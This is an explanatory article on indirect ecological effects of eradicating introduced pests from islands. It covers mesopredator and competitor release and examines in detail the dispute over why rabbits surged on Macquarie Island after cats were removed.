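# Indirect effects and mesopredator release in pest eradication programs

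## What happens to other species when one pest is removed

Conservation agencies remove introduced mammals from islands to protect native animals and plants. The introduced mammals also eat and compete with one another, so removing one species can let another increase and harm the native species the agency wanted to protect.

On a seabird island with cats, rats and rabbits, for example, the cats eat seabirds but also eat rats and rabbits. The rats eat seabird eggs and chicks. The rabbits eat plants whose roots help hold together the soil in which many seabirds dig their burrows.

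The case for removing such animals is strong. Islands make up about 5 percent of the Earth's land, yet they hold 40 percent of its globally threatened vertebrates and account for 61 percent of extinctions since the 1500s. *The global contribution of invasive vertebrate eradication* (Spatz, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) gives those figures and counts 1,550 attempts to eradicate introduced vertebrates, on 998 islands, between 1872 and 2019. Rats were the target in 820 of them, cats in 117, and rabbits and hares in 89. Of the attempts that were finished and not followed by reinvasion, 88 percent succeeded. *Past and estimated future impact of invasive alien mammals*, which models local extinctions on islands worldwide, estimates that controlling or eradicating the relevant mammals could prevent 41 to 75 percent of the predicted losses, though the benefit may be small on large, wet islands.

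Some native species have recovered strongly after a pest was removed. In *The Peruvian Diving Petrel Pelecanoides garnotii bounces back*, Méndez, Luna and Luna-Jorquera (2026) estimated that Choros Island in northern Chile had 89,876 breeding pairs of the petrel in 2024, up from 11,934 in 2013, when a restoration project cleared the island of rabbits. Rabbit removal probably doesn't explain the whole increase, because neighboring Chañaral Island lost its rabbits in the same year and its petrel colony has barely restarted. Scimex's *Lord Howe Island plants likely to recover now feral rats are gone* (2026) reports that before the 2023 eradication on Australia's Lord Howe Island, rats were heavily damaging the seeds and fruits of 21 of the 27 native plant species that researchers monitored. Even on Macquarie Island, the best-known cautionary tale in this field, blue petrels increased by an estimated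 14 percent a year after the cats were gone, according to Hindustan Times' *In 2000, cats were eradicated from Macquarie Island* (2026).

Eradication removes every individual of a pest species from an area, which permanently ends its pressure on other species. Control, which has to continue indefinitely, only reduces the pest's numbers and so leaves some of that pressure in place. An operation can target several pests at once, as the one under way on Alphonse Atoll in Seychelles does with rats, mice, feral cats and chickens, according to Seychelles Nation's *Invasive species eradication programme gets underway on Alphonse* (2026). Monitoring rarely goes beyond checking that the pest has gone, according to *Decadal change in seabird‐driven isotopes on islands with differing invasion histories*, so what happens afterwards to everything else on an island often goes unrecorded.

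### Direct, indirect and total effects

Suppose that cats on an island kill 300 seabird chicks a year and rats kill 200 (these numbers are invented). The direct effect of one species on another is its effect when everything in between is held fixed. If the cats are removed and the rats stay exactly as they were, 300 more chicks survive each year.

With no cats hunting them, the rats multiply. If they come to take 600 chicks a year, the seabirds lose 400 more to rats than before. That loss is an indirect effect of removing the cats, meaning an effect that passes through a third species. The total effect is the change that appears when the cats are gone and everything else is free to respond. Here, removing the cats saves 300 chicks a year but the rats take 400 more, so 100 fewer survive each year than when the cats were there. A field team that counts chicks before and after the removal can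 measure only this total effect, not the separate gain and loss.

A model of one pest and one native species cannot show these indirect effects, because it has no third species for an effect to pass through. The same question arises in artificial neural networks, where researchers switch off one feature (a direction or unit in the network's internal activity to which they have assigned a meaning) and other features may change.

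### Mesopredator release

In this food web, the cat is the top predator, which some papers call the "apex predator" or "superpredator". It eats both the rat and the seabird. The rat is the mesopredator, a middle-ranking predator that a larger one kills or suppresses, and the seabird is their shared prey. A species' role depends on the food web, so cats are top predators on a small island but mesopredators wherever coyotes hunt them.

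Mesopredator release is an increase in a mesopredator after its top predator declines or disappears. Takimoto and Nishijima (2022), in *A simple theory for the mesopredator release effect*, reserve the term "mesopredator release effect" for cases where the shared prey also decline. If the rats on the invented island ended up taking 350 chicks instead of 600, release would still have occurred because the rats increased, but 150 more chicks would survive each year than before the removal. In Takimoto and Nishijima's model, removing the top predator always increases the mesopredator. It reduces the shared prey only if the top predator was suppressing the mesopredator more strongly than the prey and the mesopredator's carrying capacity (the population that food and space can sustain without the interactions in the model) is high enough.

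Cats can kill breeding adult seabirds, while rats mostly take eggs and chicks, so removing cats can raise adult survival in the same years that breeding success falls. In *Indirect Effects of Introduced Predators on Seabird Islands*, Russell describes two islands where sooty terns benefited from the removal of cats even though rats remained. On Isla Isabela in Mexico, adult terns survived better and rats increased only briefly. On Ascension Island in the South Atlantic, rats took more tern chicks after the cats were gone, but adult survival rose and the tern population grew. Managers were controlling rats on both islands during and after the cat eradications, so neither case shows what unchecked rats would have done.

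Research on mesopredator release has focused much more on the predators than on their prey. *Predator interactions, mesopredator release and biodiversity conservation* (Ritchie and Johnson, 2009) tabulated 61 studies of how top predators affect mesopredators and only 20 that looked at the consequences for prey. More than 95 percent of the 61 were consistent with suppression or release, though publication bias has probably inflated that figure, as Ritchie and Johnson warn. The figure is also little help in judging how often the prey are worse off.

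### Coyotes, cats and scrub birds

The term "mesopredator release" comes from a study of birds in San Diego, where developers had built over the flat land and left fragments of native scrub in steep canyons among the houses. Soulé, Bolger and colleagues (1988), in *Reconstructed Dynamics of Rapid Extinctions of Chaparral-Requiring Birds in Urban Habitat Islands*, surveyed 37 of these fragments, from 0.4 to 104 hectares, for eight bird species that need scrub to breed. They used a questionnaire to ask residents which mammals lived there. The area of remaining scrub and the number of years since development had isolated the canyon together accounted for 86 percent of the variation in the number of bird species.

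They then gave each canyon a predator score, lowest where gray foxes lived and highest where coyotes lived without foxes. They reasoned that coyotes usually eat few birds but kill foxes and cats, which eat many. Adding the score raised the explained variation from 86 to 88 percent. The researchers described the effect as statistically significant but minor, and proposed the name "mesopredator release" for the process behind it. They had been equally careful in 1987, when they called coyote control of cats a "tentative hypothesis" in the Los Angeles Times article *Joint Study Looks Deep Into Fragile Ecology of City's Canyons*.

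The data could hardly have supported a stronger conclusion. Nobody had counted the cats, and only five canyons had the top score. Development had isolated all five within the previous 20 years, so it is hard to tell how much the birds benefited from coyotes and how much from the canyons not having been isolated long enough to lose them.

Crooks and Soulé (1999), in *Mesopredator release and avifaunal extinctions in a fragmented system*, studied 28 of the fragments again with better measurements. They set track stations every 250 meters and read them for five consecutive days in each season of a year, with a second year in five fragments where coyotes came and went. Separate teams counted the eight scrub birds. By the track index, mesopredators (cats, gray foxes, opossums, raccoons and skunks) were more than twice as abundant in fragments that coyotes never visited (1.17) as in fragments that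 coyotes visited at least once (0.52).

Comparing the same fragments over time gives better evidence than comparing different fragments, which may differ in ways other than coyote presence. Coyotes tended to use the larger ones, for example. In the 13 fragments that coyotes visited only part of the time, mesopredator activity was higher in the seasons without coyotes, and the difference was significant for foxes, cats and skunks. Fragment size cannot explain this difference because it does not change between seasons, but a shared seasonal rhythm perhaps could.

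The evidence that mesopredators reduce bird diversity is weaker. Fragments with more mesopredators had fewer scrub bird species, but once Crooks and Soulé allowed for fragment area and age, the effect of mesopredators was less than half that of either factor and no longer significant at the 5 percent level (P = 0.10). The presence of coyotes predicted bird diversity much better than mesopredator abundance did, which is surprising if coyotes help birds only by suppressing mesopredators. Perhaps track counts are a poor measure of how many birds cats kill, or perhaps coyotes lived in fragments that suited birds for some unmeasured reason.

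Cats could do the damage. Crooks and Soulé estimated from owners' reports that a fragment with 100 houses around it had about 35 hunting cats, which brought home about 525 birds a year. Some scrub species had no more than ten individuals left in a small or medium-sized fragment. Owners also feed their cats, so a shortage of birds does not reduce the number of cats. Still, fragment area has remained the steadier predictor. *Habitat Fragmentation and Scrub-Specialist Birds* (2008) resurveyed six of the fragments and found that they still tended to lose scrub birds and that the larger ones held more species.

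The San Diego result also may not apply directly to islands. Coyotes take few birds, so birds gain almost nothing directly when coyotes disappear, and the effect of any increase in cats is almost entirely a net loss. Cats on a seabird island take many birds, so removing them brings a large direct benefit. The seabirds would end up worse off only if the harm from rats exceeded that benefit.

### Killing and fear

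Top predators suppress mesopredators by killing them and by frightening them away from certain places and times. Both happened in San Diego. Coyotes killed a quarter of the radio-collared cats, and 21 percent of 219 coyote droppings contained cat remains. Foxes tended not to visit a track station on the same night as a coyote. Cats showed no clear avoidance, but 46 percent of cat owners kept their cats indoors more when they believed coyotes were nearby, so owners' fear of coyotes also helped protect birds.

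Large predators can kill enough smaller predators to reduce a whole population. In one case that Ritchie and Johnson collected, Eurasian lynx caused half of all deaths in a Swedish population of red foxes, enough to explain a decline of 10 percent a year. Large carnivores often leave the smaller predators they kill uneaten, which suggests that they are removing competitors. This sort of killing seems to be most common when the larger animal weighs about two to five times as much as the smaller. Cats outweigh rats by far more than that, so island cats presumably hunt rats just for food.

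Deaths caused by a predator do not always make a population smaller. When researchers removed coyotes, swift foxes survived better, but their density did not increase, because the movements of young foxes offset the gain in survival.

Ritchie and Johnson argue that fear of a predator can affect a population more than killing does, because an animal that avoids the best feeding grounds eats less and breeds less even if it is never caught. Tawny owls that nest near eagle owls raise fewer young, although eagle owls rarely kill them. In one experiment, red foxes gave up food in the presence of live golden jackals but not when there was only a jackal's scent or a model of one, so their response follows the apparent danger quite closely. Field studies have probably underestimated avoidance because it is harder to observe than a carcass.

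After a removal, a mesopredator's behavior can change as soon as the danger is gone, but its population needs breeding seasons to grow. Shared prey may therefore suffer before mesopredator counts rise. On Ascension Island, rats took more tern chicks without becoming more numerous, which fits this pattern, though a loss of fear is not the only possible explanation.

### Indirect effects without a mesopredator

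Removing a pest can also cause competitor release, an increase in a species after a stronger competitor is gone. On New Zealand islands with both rats and mice, rats often keep mouse numbers very low, and Russell notes that removing rats has repeatedly led to a large and rapid increase in mice.

Hyperpredation occurs when an abundant introduced prey species sustains more predators, which then kill more of a native species. Rabbits can feed cats through the months when seabirds are at sea, so more cats are present when the birds return. The predator can also be native. On the Farallon Islands off California, introduced mice do little direct harm to ashy storm petrels, but migrating burrowing owls stop there in autumn to eat the mice. A few owls stay the winter and switch to petrels in spring. The islands' petrel population fell by 34 percent between 1972 and 1992.

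A trophic cascade is an indirect effect that runs down a food chain. Pace (1999) gives an example that Aldo Leopold described in 1949, in which deer multiplied without wolves and stripped the mountainsides of plants. Usage varies, and Crooks and Soulé also called the chain of coyotes, cats and birds they studied a trophic cascade. Russell separates trophic cascades from cases in which one predator eats another and also competes with it for prey, and this distinction is more useful for removals. Because cats eat seabirds, removing cats benefits seabirds directly, and that benefit can be weighed against any harm from rats. If cats were suppressing rabbits, removing them has no direct benefit for the vegetation that could offset the extra grazing, since cats don't eat plants.

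Rabbits increased on Macquarie Island after the cat eradication and damaged the vegetation. Their increase was not mesopredator release, because rabbits are herbivores, although papers on mesopredator release regularly cite the island. If losing the cats caused the increase, the damage was a trophic cascade. However, a virus that managers had released against the rabbits was losing its effect at about the same time, which could also explain the increase.

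## Macquarie Island and the dispute over why rabbits increased

Macquarie Island, part of the Australian state of Tasmania, lies in the Southern Ocean about 1,500 kilometers southeast of the state's main island. It is 34 kilometers long and at most 5 wide, with tall tussock grass and large-leaved herbs on its steep coastal slopes. Tasmania's Parks and Wildlife Service killed the last feral cat there in 2000, and within about six years rabbits had eaten many of the slopes bare. In the *Journal of Applied Ecology* in 2009, two groups of scientists disagreed about whether the loss of the cats was enough to explain the damage, because the myxoma virus used to control the rabbits was also becoming less effective in those years.

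### Cats, rabbits and a virus

Sealers reached the island in 1810, and cats were living there by about 1820. Sealing gangs released rabbits for food in 1878, so the cats had already lived there without rabbits for about 60 years. In *The importance of integrating science and management*, Kirkpatrick (2009) describes how botanists in the 1950s feared that the tussock and large herbs would not survive the grazing.

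The first attempts at control achieved little. Managers laid poisoned oats in the early 1960s, and in 1966 they released myxoma virus, which causes the rabbit disease myxomatosis. The virus did not take hold, presumably because no insect on the island carried it from rabbit to rabbit. In 1968 they introduced the European rabbit flea and kept releasing it for ten years, until it had spread across the island. A second release of the virus, in December 1978, worked. Terauds, Doube and colleagues (2014), in *Using long-term population trends of an invasive herbivore to quantify the impact*, estimate that the island had about 355,000 rabbits in June 1977 and only 20,000 to 30,000 within ten years of the release. The tussock and large herbs grew back. However, staff had to keep reintroducing the virus, which they did every year by shooting rabbits with air-gun pellets soaked in it.

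As rabbits became scarce, the cats ran short of food. *Macquarie Island flora and fauna management* (Brothers and Copson, 1988) reports that this shortage was already reducing cat numbers in 1983, when the Parks and Wildlife Service decided to eradicate the cats. The remaining cats preyed more on other animals. Sightings of wekas, flightless birds introduced from New Zealand, fell from 326 in 1976 to 23 in 1986, and Brothers and Copson attribute most of that decline to cats. *The response of burrow-nesting petrels and other vulnerable bird species* (Brothers and Bone, 2008) concludes that cats also killed more burrowing petrels after the virus reduced rabbit numbers. Rabbit control had therefore harmed seabirds indirectly, which made removing the cats more urgent. An intensive campaign began in 1998 and killed the last cat in 2000, according to *Methodology and challenges of a complex multi-species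 eradication in the sub-Antarctic* (Springer, 2016), though some papers give 2001.

By then rabbits were already increasing. Terauds and colleagues date the start of a slow rise to the mid-to-late 1990s. The rise steepened after 2000, and the population peaked at about 221,600 in late 2005, a little over 60 percent of the 1977 peak.

These totals come from small samples. Observers scanned fixed two-hectare areas with binoculars for about 15 minutes, once a month, and the researchers scaled the counts up to the whole island. When they scanned some of the same areas with a thermal camera in 2010 and 2011, they found about 2.3 times as many rabbits, so they corrected the entire series by that ratio. But the true ratio may have varied. Brothers and Bone warn that regrowing vegetation changed how visible rabbits were in many count areas between 1988 and 1999. If tall tussock was hiding rabbits,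 the totals for the 1990s are too low, and part of the later increase came from rabbits becoming easier to see as they ate their cover.

The original count areas also missed much of the coastal slopes, where rabbits seemed to be increasing fastest. The Parks and Wildlife Service added seven more areas in 2005. The last years before the dispute therefore have two sets of estimates, and the set that includes the new areas is higher.

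### Measuring the damage

*Indirect effects of invasive species removal devastate World Heritage Island* (Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues, 2009) combined the rabbit counts with vegetation plots and satellite images. *Changes in vegetation on Macquarie Island 2000 to 2007* (Bergstrom, Kiefer and colleagues, 2013) describes the vegetation survey. In 2001 Kate Kiefer marked out 18 plots, each 25 square meters, in a range of vegetation types. In each plot she placed five one-meter squares at random and estimated by eye how much of the ground each kind of plant covered. The team repeated the estimates in the same plots in April 2007.

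To cover the whole island, researchers compared satellite images from December 2000 and March 2007. They averaged the later image's 2.4-meter pixels to match the earlier image's 25-meter pixels. They also corrected both images for terrain, lighting and haze, because a shifted shadow can look like a change in vegetation. Nearly 40 percent of the island had changed, almost 20 percent of it moderately or severely, according to Dana Bergstrom in innovations-report's *While the cat's away*. In the worst places, dense stands of tall plants had become grazed lawn or bare ground.

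The percentage is uncertain because it comes from only two images. One dates from early summer and the other from early autumn, when at least one of the island's common cushion plants dies back in patches, so a little of the difference may be seasonal. More images would have made the estimate more reliable, but Fitzgerald, Kirkpatrick and Scott (2023) note that the island is rarely free of cloud.

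Even without the satellite data, there is evidence that rabbits damaged the vegetation. Kirkpatrick's paper includes a 2009 photograph of a small plot that managers fenced against rabbits in 1975. A large-leaved herb, *Stilbocarpa polaris*, fills the plot but is absent outside the fence. The weather is the same on both sides, so grazing is the obvious explanation. Both groups in the dispute accepted that rabbits had caused the damage but disagreed about why there were so many of them.

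### The objections

Bergstrom and colleagues wrote that the return of high rabbit numbers could be "clearly ascribed to the removal of cats". They based this on statistical models relating yearly rabbit numbers to weather and to the presence or absence of cats and the Myxoma virus. In *Cats, rabbits, Myxoma virus, and vegetation on Macquarie Island*, Dowding, Murphy and colleagues objected first to how these models handled the virus.

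The models treated the virus as either present or absent, and as equally effective whenever it was present. With all the data from 1974 onward, the virus and rainfall were the best predictors of rabbit numbers. Cats became a significant predictor only when Bergstrom and colleagues removed the virus variable and used only the years after the virus was released. This objection is serious because a virus recorded as present throughout the data cannot account for any change in rabbit numbers. The cat variable changes only once, around 2000, so its estimated effect would include the effects of anything else that changed at about that time.

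The supply of virus did change at about that time. Managers had no new stock from early 1999 to late 2000, and they saved what they had for the places where rabbits were doing the most harm. The manufacturer made a final batch in October 2000, with an expiry date of April 2002. Staff kept using it over smaller and smaller areas until it ran out in 2006.

The virus may also have become less effective. Blood samples from 2004 showed that many live rabbits had antibodies, so they had survived exposure to the virus. Springer, one of Dowding's co-authors, later described this as resistance, but the 2009 comment said only that the samples were consistent with a decline in effectiveness. Bergstrom and colleagues had cited numerous rabbit carcasses below the coastal slopes in April 2007 as a sign that the virus was still killing rabbits. However, carcasses alone cannot show what share of the rabbits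 the virus killed, and some may have starved by 2007.

Dowding and colleagues also pointed out that rabbits established themselves in the 1870s, when cats had been on the island for decades, and reached high numbers around 1950, 1965 and 1977, when nobody was managing the cats. Bergstrom and colleagues replied that seabirds were far more plentiful when the rabbits arrived, so cats had plenty of other prey, whereas by 1997 rabbits were the only dominant item in the cats' diet. This explains how rabbits became established in the 1870s better than it explains their high numbers around 1977. Abundant seabirds may also have fed a larger number of cats, which would have made it harder for the first rabbits to survive.

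The two sides also argued over how many rabbits the cats could eat. Bergstrom and colleagues calculated that the cats could eat between 4,000 and 13,700 rabbits, which was most or all of the rabbits they thought were on the island. Dowding and colleagues replied that the calculation left out births. In the 1974–75 season, each breeding female produced an average of 19.3 young, so 2,000 females would produce almost 40,000 a year.

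With that many births, cats alone could not have held the rabbits down, but they could still have made a difference. A population with 2,000 breeding females must lose almost 40,000 rabbits a year to all causes to stay the same size. If the calculation for the cats is a yearly figure, they accounted for between a tenth and a third of those deaths. Without cats, the population would grow unless most of the rabbits they would have eaten died of something else.

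Dowding and colleagues raised food as the third factor. After 20 years with few rabbits, the slopes were full of plants that rabbits like to eat, and the researchers thought it "almost certain" that this had helped the increase. They added that autumns had been warmer than average in four of the six years after 2001, which may have helped young rabbits survive. Brothers and Bone think rain also mattered. Days with heavy rain (more than 12 millimeters) rose from about 9 a year in the 1970s to 13 a year after 1998. They suggest that flooded burrows pushed rabbits off the flatter ground and onto the better-drained coastal slopes. That would help explain where the damage was worst, but flooding also drowns or chills young rabbits, so it should have slowed the increase overall.

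### The new models in the reply

Bergstrom, Lucieer and colleagues replied in *Management implications of the Macquarie Island trophic cascade revisited* with new models for 1991 to 2006. This time they measured the virus by the number of "hits" each year, meaning live rabbits that staff shot with a virus-soaked pellet. To allow for the expiry date, they set hits to 1 for each year from 2003 to 2006, as if the virus was still circulating but nobody was adding to it. They ran the models on both the lower and the higher set of rabbit estimates.

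The models predict the base-10 logarithm of rabbit numbers. Adding to a logarithm multiplies the original number, so each coefficient converts to a multiplier. A coefficient of 0.165 for the absence of cats means that, for the same number of hits, rabbit numbers were 1.46 times as high without cats as with them (10^0.165 = 1.46).

| Rabbit estimates | Cats absent (coefficient) | Multiplier | One virus hit (coefficient) | Fall in yearly hits that would match the cat effect |
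|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | +0.165 (P = 0.004) | 1.46 | −0.00034 (P = 0.033) | about 490 |
| Higher | +0.248 (P = 0.007) | 1.77 | −0.00039 (P = 0.11) | about 640 |

Bergstrom and colleagues put the effect of cats at about 20,000 rabbits with the lower estimates and 40,000 with the higher ones. They described the effect of the virus as small, and it was not statistically significant with the higher estimates. They concluded that cats had been keeping rabbit numbers down.

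The virus effect looks small because its coefficient is for one pellet hitting one rabbit. One fewer hit raises rabbit numbers by less than 0.1%, but 500 fewer hits a year raise them by a factor of 10^(500 × 0.00034), or 1.48, slightly more than the smaller cat effect. A fall of 1,000 hits would more than double rabbit numbers, a larger increase than either cat effect. Whether the virus mattered less than the cats therefore depends on how far the number of effective hits fell.

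The reply's chart of hits per year has a scale that goes up to 1,600, so some years probably had well over 1,000. Bergstrom and colleagues say that hits dropped in 2000 but that later years were mostly within or above the earlier range. By that count, staff were infecting as many rabbits as before, so if the expired virus still worked, its decline can explain little of the increase. If it didn't work, the effective number of hits fell by a whole year's total, which could easily have been 500. The new models set the figure to 1, which amounts to assuming that the virus had more or less stopped working. On that assumption, the loss of the virus could have mattered as much as the loss of the cats, and the word "small" is misleading.

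The number of hits is also an awkward measure, because it would tend to rise with the number of rabbits and hide some of the virus's effect. Staff could hit more rabbits when there were more to shoot at, and they concentrated on the places with the worst damage.

The models also had at most 16 years of data, and 2001 and 2002 were the only years when the cats were gone but virus hits were still recorded. In the other cat-free years both controls were missing, so separating the two effects depends heavily on those two years. Rabbits also need several years to build up after a control weakens, so the figures for 2001 and 2002 are a poor guide to what would eventually have happened without cats. Even the best models had limited support, scoring 0.53 and 0.39 on a standard scale that divides a total weight of 1 among the models compared.

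Finally, both multipliers are far smaller than the fivefold increase that Terauds and colleagues estimate between 2001 and 2006. The comparison is rough, since the models average over several years and the fivefold figure is measured from a low point to a high one. But the gap is large enough that other causes could explain much of the increase.

### Two causes at once

Bergstrom and colleagues said that they could not test whether cats and the virus had affected each other's impact on rabbits. The test requires estimating an interaction term, the part of a joint effect that is not the sum of the separate effects. This takes data from all four combinations of cats and virus (both, each alone, and neither), and the data from the island covered only three.

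| | Virus in use | No virus |
|---|---|---|
| Cats present | 1979 to 2000 | Before December 1978 |
| Cats absent | 2001 to 2006 | No data |

The logarithm of rabbit numbers is *a* with both controls in place, *a* + *b* when only the cats are missing, *a* + *c* when only the virus is missing, and *a* + *b* + *c* + *d* when both are missing, where *d* is the interaction. Data exist for the first three combinations, which give *a*, *b* and *c*. Only the fourth contains *d*, so no statistical method can estimate it from the other three.

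There are good reasons to think *d* was not zero. Dowding and colleagues point out that rabbits with myxomatosis go blind but keep moving about, so cats may have caught some that would otherwise have recovered. They also cite experiments in dry parts of Australia, where predators could keep rabbit numbers low but lost control once rabbits became abundant. The numbers on Macquarie fit that pattern. Brothers and Bone give the cat population as about 250 adults. If it stayed near that level, there were about 1,400 rabbits for each cat at the 1977 peak and only about 100 in the 1980s and early 1990s. Cats may have been irrelevant at the peak but important in the later period. Dowding and colleagues mention this possibility but say there is no evidence for or against it.

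If that is what happened, both sides were partly right, because the virus made rabbits scarce enough for cats to limit their numbers, and rabbits increased when both controls weakened. The high numbers of the 1970s would show only that cats could not control rabbits without the virus. The increase also could not be meaningfully divided between the cats and the virus, because part of it required both controls to weaken.

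If the virus had stopped working by 2003, as the new models assume, then the missing data did exist, because 2003 to 2006 were years with neither cats nor virus. But an estimate of the interaction would have rested on comparing those four years with just two others. Staff stopped releasing the virus altogether in 2006, which began a clear period without cats or virus releases. The rabbits then declined, to about 136,000 in 2010, but both sides thought a third factor, food, was probably running out.

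The timing does not settle the dispute either. Kirkpatrick argues that the increase fits the expiry of the last virus in 2002 better than the death of the last cat, which he dates to 2001, but a one-year gap means little in a population that takes several years to grow. The slow rise in the mid-to-late 1990s is more informative because it seems to have started before the virus supply failed in 1999, whereas managers had been trapping cats intensively since 1996. This favors cat removal as the cause, though the vegetation was recovering in the same years and the early counts are uncertain.

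Removing the cats and the decline of the virus probably both contributed to the increase. The evidence does not support the claim that removing the cats was clearly the cause, or Brothers and Bone's claim that it is "erroneous" to think it played a part. Most later accounts give several causes. Even the Australian Antarctic Division, where Bergstrom and several of her co-authors worked, mentioned both the eradication of cats and the declining effectiveness of the virus in its 2020 description of the increase. Springer still gives more weight to the virus and the regrown vegetation.

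### What the managers expected

Bergstrom and colleagues had called the damage inadvertent and not fully anticipated. Dowding and colleagues replied that the Parks and Wildlife Service had recognized in its 1996 plan for removing the cats that rabbits might increase. The plan included a budget for the virus and made rabbit control part of the operation. Bergstrom and colleagues accepted this but said the plan mentioned the possibility in a single sentence. They read the plan as mostly about what cats would do to seabirds if managers kept reducing the rabbits and left the cats alone.

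The managers foresaw the direction of the change but not its size. They expected the virus to keep working. Brothers and Copson wrote in 1988 that rabbit control would have to continue indefinitely, and warned that the gains would quickly disappear if it lapsed. Kirkpatrick says that nobody in 1996 could have predicted that production of the virus would end in 2000. He has often published with the plan's author, so he is not a neutral judge, but nothing in the reply contradicts him on this point.

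The slow response afterward is harder to defend. Managers knew by 2000 that they would get no more virus, but the Parks and Wildlife Service began planning to eradicate the rabbits only in late 2004 and received funding in 2007. Bergstrom and colleagues argue that the delay reflected a belief that cats had never had much effect on rabbit numbers. If managers had expected a large increase, they might have turned to other control methods as soon as they learned that virus production was ending.

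The cost was also in dispute. Bergstrom and colleagues had written that further conservation work would cost more than AU$24 million. Many readers took this as the price of having removed the cats, but Dowding and colleagues showed that the bill would have been much the same with cats on the island. The government had planned since 1991 to deal with the rabbits, rats and mice once suitable methods existed, and most of the money was for bait, ships and helicopters. The operation went ahead and had removed all three species by 2014. The harm from the increase in rabbits was several years of damage to plants, soil and birds. Some of that damage may last, since Tasmania has listed four of the island's plant species as endangered.

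Bergstrom and colleagues had also suggested that a larger program covering several pests might have worked better than proceeding one step at a time. Dowding and colleagues answered that nobody knew how to eradicate rabbits or rodents from an island of that size when the cat campaign began. The only alternative was to leave the cats there longer, and cats killed an estimated 60,000 seabirds a year in the 1970s.

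### Birds that gained and birds that lost

Petrels responded quickly to the loss of the cats. Grey petrels began breeding on the island again around 1999, after an absence of at least 80 years. Blue petrels and fairy prions, which had survived on rock stacks just offshore, began nesting on the main island. Dowding and colleagues also list Cape petrels as breeding there for the first time, but Brothers and Bone suspect that a few pairs had always nested offshore and had moved to better sites.

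Petrels could still have suffered from mesopredator release, because the island also had ship rats. Bergstrom and colleagues calculated that eradicating the cats had spared 36,600 rats and 103,000 mice. Dowding and colleagues objected that this calculation, like the one for rabbits, ignored births, and that nobody had shown that cats were limiting the rodents. Rats were already much more common by 1999, before the last cat died, and Brothers and Bone think that a milder climate and thicker vegetation may have been responsible. Petrels returned despite the increase in rats, and blue petrels even nested at low altitude in an area where rats lived. However, managers poisoned rats near some of the offshore stacks between 1999 and 2003.

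There is no reliable sign that cats regularly hunted albatrosses, so removing the cats brought them little or no direct benefit. But three of the island's four albatross species nest on the steep slopes where rabbits did the most damage. *Introduced species and extreme weather as key drivers of reproductive output* (Cleeland, Pardo and colleagues, 2020) used records of marked birds from 1995 to 2014 to test whether rabbits had affected albatross breeding. The study examined breeding probability, the chance that an adult breeds in a given year, and breeding success, the chance that a breeding attempt produces a fledged chick.

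Breeding probability fell in all three species when rabbits were abundant. At the worst point it was 35 percent lower than at the start of the study in black-browed albatrosses, 50 percent lower in grey-headed albatrosses and 26 percent lower in light-mantled albatrosses. Differences in rabbit density accounted for 76, 39 and 33 percent of the variation over time, respectively. (The Australian Antarctic Division's summary of the study mistakenly gives this range, 33 to 76 percent, as the size of the fall in breeding.)

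Rabbits reduced breeding success only in black-browed albatrosses, where it fell by 45 percent, to a low of 0.17. Heavy January rain also seemed to harm this species. Rabbits alone explained 23 percent of the variation in breeding success and rain alone explained 28 percent, but together they explained only 33 percent, so their effects overlap and are hard to separate.

Cleeland and colleagues suggest that adult albatrosses returned to slopes of mud and dead tussock and put off breeding until conditions improved. Birds that did nest had less material to build with and less shelter from wind, rain and predatory skuas. Grazing and burrowing also loosened the soil and made landslips more likely. Albatrosses live long enough to skip a season with little harm, but skipping year after year leaves fewer young birds to replace the adults that die in fisheries.

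The study covers only one rise and fall in rabbit numbers, so anything else that changed over the same years could have produced a similar pattern. The time lags also need careful interpretation. Light-mantled albatrosses, which nest all over the island, bred less about six months after rabbit numbers peaked. The other two species nest in the south, and their breeding fell four and a half years after the island-wide peak. The longer lag has some basis, because rabbit numbers in the middle and south of the island peaked about four and a half years later than in the north.

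The best evidence that rabbits were responsible is that breeding probability rose again as rabbit numbers fell toward zero, by 18 percent in black-browed, 44 percent in grey-headed and 20 percent in light-mantled albatrosses.

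## Listing the indirect effects before a removal

A planner can look for indirect effects by listing the species that eat the pest, compete with it or serve as its food, and asking how each would respond to the pest's removal. Mesopredator release is one possible effect, and the table lists others.

| Link to the pest | What may follow its removal | What to check beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| A second pest competes with it | The second pest increases (competitor release) | Whether the second pest turns up in small areas cleared of the first |
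| Introduced or newly arrived predators live on it | They turn to native prey | Remains of native prey in nests, droppings and stomachs |
| Native predators live on it | They go hungry and breed less | How much other prey is within reach |
| It eats weeds | The weeds spread | What grows inside fenced plots |
| It eats a native predator's young | The native predator increases | Whether that predator already takes the protected species |
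| It drives out native shorebirds | The birds return and eat the grazers on the shore, so seaweed recovers | What lives on similar islands without the pest |

It is hard to know how often such effects outweigh the benefit of a removal. Ballari, Kuebbing and Nuñez (2016), in *Potential problems of removing one invasive species at a time*, found only eight studies that compared how native species fared with two invasive vertebrates and with just one of them. On average, the native species did slightly worse with one invader than with two. But 93 of the 128 measurements concerned invasive fish and only 19 came from islands, so the average is a poor guide to the effects of removing rats or goats from a seabird island.

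### Competitor release

Rats and mice eat many of the same foods, and a ship rat weighs about eight times as much as a house mouse. In *Rats dying for mice*, Caut, Casanovas and colleagues (2007) modeled how rat control affects mice. Mice increase dramatically when managers control only rats, and they can also increase when managers control both species at once. As an invented example, if baiting kills 200 mice but the shortage of rats lets 300 more survive, the island ends up with 100 more mice than before. In the model, this effect grows as control becomes stronger and more specific. Eradicating both species avoids the problem, but an operation that kills every rat and misses a few mice could make it worse.

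In *Unexpected consequences of control*, Ruscoe, Ramsey and colleagues (2011) ran a field test in New Zealand on introduced stoats, possums, rats and mice. They measured populations before and after removals, at treated and untreated sites, so they could discount changes that happened everywhere. Mice increased after rats were removed, and rats increased after the removal of possums, which are herbivores. Controlling stoats, the top predator, had no measurable effect on rats or mice. A planner there who had looked only for mesopredator release would have prepared for the wrong problem. The stoat result may not hold in every forest, since *Abundance and Dynamics of Small Mammals in New Zealand* reports that sustained stoat trapping in beech forests raises rat activity.

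Bridgman (2012), in *Interactions between ship rats and house mice*, estimated the effect of rat control on mouse numbers at eight sites in Pureora Forest Park, New Zealand. Managers controlled rats at four of the sites in the first year and at the other four in the second. In the statistical model, rat control multiplied the number of mice by 2.9 (a coefficient of 1.05 on the natural log scale). Mice also left footprints in four times as many tracking tunnels. These multipliers are rough because the study caught only 116 different mice. Many rats survived the control, so a complete removal could have a larger effect.

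It is less clear how rats keep mouse numbers low. Bridgman put food in boxes that only mice could enter and found no sign that mice used them at sites without rat control. In captivity, 58 to 75 percent of wild-caught ship rats, depending on the experiment, were aggressive toward a live mouse behind a wire screen. Bridgman concludes that rats suppress mice mainly by preying on them and frightening them away from food. If so, the increase in mice is a case of mesopredator release.

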